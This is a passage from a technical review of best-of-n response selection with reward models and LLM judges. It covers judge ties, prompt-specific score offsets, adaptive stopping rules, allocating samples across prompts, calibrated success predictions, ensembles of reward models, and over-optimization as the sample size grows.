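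Ties caused much of the loss in selection quality. The judge used only about 20 different ratings and gave both responses the same rating in 67 percent of pairs. If four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge rates them all the same, choosing at random yields an average score of 0.74 instead of 0.90. When the judge rated two responses differently, it gave the better one the higher rating 68 percent of the time.

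Landesberg then compared five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation was higher than within-prompt correlation for every judge, so it made all of them look better at choosing than they were. However, sorting the judges by overall correlation gives the same order as sorting by recovery, while sorting by within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. Five judges are too few to conclude much from this. A developer who wants to know how useful a judge is should measure recovery directly.

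The candidates in the test should also resemble those in actual use. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2 percent, although it was no better at distinguishing the original four. In a small pilot with four samples from a single model, which is how people usually do best-of-n, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of only 2.2 percent. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

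### Breaking ties by comparing responses

A judge that gives two responses the same rating may still be able to identify the better one. To test this, Landesberg showed GPT-5 both responses in each of 7,000 pairs and asked it to choose.

| Method | Ties | Recovery, best of two |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

Of these pairs, 500 included the unhelpful response, which made both methods look better. The most informative pairs were the 3,662 where the ratings were tied but the reference scores differed. GPT-5 chose a response in nearly all of them, and 78.5 percent of those choices were right. It could tell the responses apart, but its ratings were too coarse to show the difference.

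Direct comparison was less successful with four responses. Comparing every pair takes six calls to the judge instead of four, and each call includes two responses. In a test on 100 prompts, this lowered GPT-4.1-mini's recovery from 26.2 to 12.3 percent and used 2.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost. GPT-5's recovery fell from 79.8 to 68.6 percent on 40 prompts. The 79.8 percent is so far from the 21 percent in the main test that this small sample is weak evidence of GPT-5's usual performance. But neither result supports replacing ratings with comparisons without testing both.

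Rating each response several times and averaging is another way to break ties. With five ratings per response, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99 to 29 percent, and accuracy rose from 48.4 to 51.4 percent on a set of 500 prompts. Landesberg got most of this gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20 by rating every response once, then repeating the ratings for just the top two if their scores were close.

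Ties are mainly a problem for judges that write ratings, because a reward model with a numerical output rarely gives two different responses the same score. Averaging several ratings doesn't remove all ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten one-digit ratings from each of two Claude models, and 27 percent of pairs were still tied for one model and 36 percent for the other.

### Stopping at a fixed score

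Best-of-n samples the same number of responses for every prompt, even if the first is excellent. A developer can save money by sampling one response at a time and stopping when a score reaches a threshold. This rule compares scores with a fixed number, so prompt offsets now affect when sampling stops.

Suppose the quality of responses to prompts L and M is spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the scores match quality exactly. Sampling stops when a response scores at least 3 or after 20 responses. A quarter of responses pass, so each prompt needs about four on average. If L's scores are raised by 3 and M's are lowered by 2, sampling for L stops after the first response, while sampling for M continues to 20 because no response can pass.

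| Prompt | Range of scores | Average responses sampled | Average quality of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, original | 0 to 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| M, original | 0 to 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| L, plus 3 | 3 to 7 | 1 | 2.0 |
| M, minus 2 | −2 to 2 | 20 | 3.8 |

The rule accepts L's first response however bad it is. It never accepts a response to M, so it samples until it reaches the limit. Together, the two prompts take 21 responses instead of 8, and average quality falls from 3.5 to 2.9.

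A threshold can also accept a different share of new data. Most thresholds set on HelpSteer accepted a much larger share of HelpSteer2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found much less change between the two halves of HelpSteer, where thresholds that kept 30 percent of one half kept 26 to 35 percent of the other.

The larger share doesn't necessarily mean that the thresholds failed. The accepted HelpSteer2 responses had average human ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, almost the same as the 3.17 to 3.38 on the original halves. However, the share of accepted responses rated below 2 was higher on HelpSteer2, at 3.4 to 8.5 percent, than on the original halves, at 0.4 to 3.1 percent. The two datasets had different annotators, so we can't compare their ratings exactly. It is safest for a developer to recheck both the acceptance rate and the quality of accepted responses whenever the prompts change.

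### Setting a threshold for each prompt

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, reject a fixed threshold because the range of reward scores varies widely between prompts. They treat sampling as a version of Pandora's box, a problem from economics in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes, can stop at any time and keeps the best prize found.

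If another response costs c, it is worth sampling only while the expected improvement is greater than c. The best threshold τ is therefore the score at which the two are equal:

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

where v is the score of a new response. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 4, the left side is (4 − τ)²/8. If c is 0.125, τ is 3, the threshold in the example. Adding 3 to every score for the prompt raises τ to 6, so the rule makes exactly the same decisions as before. But if we double the scores, so that they run from 0 to 8, τ becomes 6.6 and the rule samples 5.7 responses on average instead of 4. The threshold adjusts to a prompt offset but not to a prompt-specific scale, because larger gaps between scores make another response look more valuable.

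In practice, nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance. Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper part from the responses sampled so far. They also convert each score v into an *acceptance rate*,

min(2eᵛ / (eᵛ + eᵏ), 1)

where k is an estimate of the prompt's 99th percentile. A response at or above that level has a rate of 1, one that scores a point lower has a rate of 0.54, and one that scores two points lower has a rate of 0.24. An offset moves v and k together and cancels. A change of scale does not, so prompts with stretched scores can still get extra samples they don't need.

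The method was tested on 960 responses to each of 200 prompts from each of four language models, scored by two reward models. For acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it needed 15 to 35 percent fewer responses than best-of-n to reach the same rate. Because the same reward models guided the sampling and measured the results, this reduction is evidence of efficiency but not of what people would prefer. Users may also wait longer, because the method generates responses one after another, while best-of-n can generate them all at once.

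### Replacing scores with percentiles

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) avoids the scale problem by using reward percentiles within each prompt, much as InfAlign does. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so the possible saving is easy to calculate.

The best of N responses has an average percentile of N/(N + 1), or 1 − 1/(N + 1). If we instead sample one at a time and stop at the first percentile above t, we need 1/(1 − t) responses on average, and the accepted one has an average percentile of (1 + t)/2. Writing M for the average number of responses, this equals 1 − 1/(2M). The two methods give the same average percentile when

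M = (N + 1)/2

so sequential sampling needs about half as many responses. To match best-of-40, for example, it needs 20.5 on average, a saving of about 49 percent.

Waiting for 20 responses in a row would be slow. Jacobson and colleagues therefore generate one batch and then decide whether to generate a second. If the best response so far has percentile u, a second batch of N responses is expected to improve it by

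N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1)

Ten more responses add 0.038 on average when u = 0.9, but only 0.002 when u = 0.98. If the second batch must add at least 0.001 per response, or 0.01 in total, to be worth generating, it is worth generating only when u = 0.9.

The difficulty is knowing u, because a batch shows which response scored highest but not how unusual that score is among all the responses the model might give. Jacobson and colleagues trained a predictor on other prompts to estimate this from the pattern of scores in the first batch. In simulations with four language models, three reward models and two sets of prompts, they matched best-of-40 with 10.1 percent fewer responses. The saving would have been 25.0 percent if they had known the percentiles, so estimation errors eliminated more than half of the possible saving.

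They also measured how long the first batch took, and were less willing to generate a second when the server was slow. In simulations that added a charge for waiting time, the saving in total cost depended heavily on how the server handled batches. The saving was close to zero when large batches took no longer than small ones. When the time was proportional to batch size and the charge for waiting was high, the saving was 28.2 percent, compared with 9.9 percent when the method ignored the first batch's time.

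A drawback of using percentiles for adaptive sampling is that, with known percentiles, every prompt needs the same number of responses on average, however difficult it is. The stopping rule saves samples only when an early response happens to be unusually good for its prompt. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They say that when rewards already mean the same thing on every prompt, such as whether an answer is correct, leaving them unchanged optimizes average accuracy, while percentiles optimize performance relative to each prompt.

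### Giving hard prompts more samples

When several prompts share a sampling budget, a developer can give more samples to the prompts that would benefit most. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts and 50 samples. Each response has a 95 percent chance of being correct for the first prompt and a 5 percent chance for the second. With 25 samples for each prompt, the expected number of prompts with a correct answer is 1.72. If we instead take ten samples for each and give the other 30 to whichever prompt still lacks a correct answer, the expected number rises to 1.87.

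AdaBoN does the same with numerical rewards. It takes a few samples for each prompt, estimates a smooth distribution of scores for each prompt, and calculates how much each additional sample is expected to raise the best score. Then it assigns the remaining samples one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain. Since each extra sample for a prompt is expected to help less than the one before, this procedure finds the best way to divide the samples if the estimated distributions are right.

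As the earlier table of uses shows, offsets cancel in these gains, but a prompt-specific scale does not. Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model, AdaBoN consistently beat an equal division of the budget and remained competitive when the equal division had 20 percent more samples. But the same reward model again guided the allocation and measured the results, so stretched scores would make a prompt's gains look larger in both.

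AdaBoN helps only when it can divide its budget among several prompts. Jacobson and colleagues point out that with a single prompt, it uses the whole budget and takes twice as long as best-of-n because it generates two batches.

For questions with right and wrong answers, a score that predicts success gives a more direct rule. If each response is correct with probability p, the number of responses needed for a probability C of at least one correct answer is

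N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For a 90 percent chance, a question with p = 0.5 needs 4 responses and one with p = 0.1 needs 22.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, apply this formula to process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not only the finished answer. They found that even the best of these models often overestimate the chance of success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. An overestimate can make the formula give too few responses. If the true probability is 0.1 and the reward model predicts 0.5, the formula gives 4 responses, and the chance of a correct answer is only 34 percent instead of the intended 90 percent.

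To correct the predictions, Park and colleagues had the language model finish each partial solution many times and counted how often the final answer was right. They then trained the reward model to predict several quantiles of the success probability. A developer can use a low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, as a cautious estimate when deciding how many samples to draw. Using the average instead would result in too few samples for questions that are harder than they look. Their method reduced the computation used for sampling without lowering accuracy on mathematics problems.

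*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. A process reward model's original scores nearly all fell in the same narrow range, so they were not useful for deciding how many responses to sample for each question. The calibrated scores were useful for this, but the method used them only to set the number of samples and still chose the final response by the original scores.

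The formula gives the chance that the sample contains a correct response, not the chance that the reward model will select it. Park and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the model can perfectly distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. The judges in Landesberg's audit fell far short of perfect discrimination.

### Declining to answer or asking for help

Sometimes the best of n responses is still bad, and the system should decline to answer or pass the question to a stronger model. Percentiles and centered scores can't support this decision, because they only compare responses to the same prompt. The best of ten responses is at about the 91st percentile on average, even if all ten are wrong. The decision requires a score with an absolute meaning, such as a calibrated probability of success. Park and colleagues suggest using their predictions this way, but in their experiments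 they gave the hardest questions the largest budget.

Landesberg tested whether a small gap between the top two scores identifies the prompts where a better judge would help most. Although offsets cancel in the gap, using it was almost no better than choosing prompts at random. Choices with a large gap were slightly more likely to be right, but when they were wrong, the loss in quality tended to be larger.

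The average score of a prompt's responses was also useful, because prompts with low averages generally had more to gain from a better judge. When a better judge could handle half of the prompts, choosing them by both the gap and the average achieved 31 percent of the largest possible improvement over choosing at random. The average, which plain best-of-n ignores, can therefore help decide when not to trust its result.

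Landesberg also asked the judge for a 95 percent confidence interval with each rating and sent the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals to the better judge. This gave 26 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 5 percent using the gap. The intervals were too narrow, since only 74 percent contained the reference score, but their relative widths were still useful for choosing which prompts to send.

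### Combining several reward models

A developer who doesn't want to rely on one reward model can combine scores from several. Prompt offsets then become a problem even for plain best-of-n, because each model can have a different offset for the same prompt.

If each reward model m adds a constant cₘ to all its scores for a prompt, the mean score of every response rises by the average of the cₘ, so the order of the responses doesn't change. The order can change if we use the median or the minimum instead. The table shows three reward models' scores for two responses, P and Q, before and after we add 5 to both of model 1's scores.

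| | P | Q | P, with offset | Q, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Model 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Model 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Median | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At first, P has the higher mean, median, and minimum. After the offset, P still has the higher mean, but Q has the higher median and minimum. Model 1 scores P much higher than Q, but its scores are now too high to affect the minimum. The offset doesn't change how any individual model ranks P and Q.

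Eisenstein and colleagues try to prevent this with the penalty described earlier, which pulls the sum of each training pair's scores towards zero. If the penalty made each model's scores for P and Q average exactly zero, model 1 would score them 1.5 and −1.5, and models 2 and 3 would score them −0.1 and 0.1. The minimum would then favor P, because its lowest score is −0.1 and Q's is −1.5, while the median would favor Q, because two of the three models score it higher. Adding an offset to a model's scores before this step would not change either result.

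Another cautious way to combine scores is to subtract their standard deviation from their mean, which also requires comparable offsets. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need the penalty because the labels already determine the level of the scores.

### Why a larger n can select errors

*Over-optimization* is a separate problem that would remain even if every offset were removed. A reward score reflects both a response's quality and the reward model's error, so choosing the highest score favors responses with large positive errors. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one has such an error.

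If quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, then on average half of the selected response's score is error.

| Responses sampled | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

In this case, quality keeps improving, but the score overstates it by a growing amount. The result can be worse if some bad responses contain something that earns a very high score. If 1 percent of responses are like this, a sample of 4 includes at least one of them 4 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 does so 63 percent of the time. Larger samples would then eventually lower the quality of the selected response. Subtracting a constant from every score for the prompt would not change this, because the same bad response would still rank first.

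Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors that selection favors by training 25 reward models for each task and model size. They built them on language models from five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. The 25 reward models in each set were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of up to 64 responses, it scored its choices much higher than models from other pretraining runs did. This gap grew with n and persisted in larger models. For summaries and dialogues, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

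Reward models from the same pretraining run also gave high scores to each other's choices, so they share many errors. Groups of five from different pretraining runs were more reliable than groups that differed only in later training, and both were better than a single model. However, pretraining several language models is expensive, and averaging their scores reduces only the errors that differ between models. Even the groups from different pretraining runs had errors in common, and when used in reinforcement learning they still rewarded formulaic answers in dialogue and overly long summaries.

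Landesberg's repeated ratings, which raised accuracy by three percentage points, have the same limit. They average out random variation in a judge's answers, but they don't correct a consistent preference for the wrong response.

Stopping early doesn't remove the scoring errors that help a response get selected. If responses are independent, two with the same score have the same expected quality, even if one was sampled third and the other hundredth. An adaptive rule that reaches the same scores with fewer samples saves money, but the scores of the responses it selects contain about as much error.

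A more reliable remedy is to choose n using quality labels that don't come from the reward model. A developer can take prompts with many labeled responses, such as the 32 per prompt in the PPE benchmark, repeatedly draw samples of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and record the labeled quality of the response the reward model scores highest in each sample. If quality stops rising with n while the reward score keeps rising, further sampling mainly selects responses that the reward model overrates. The developer should then use a smaller n or improve how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt.
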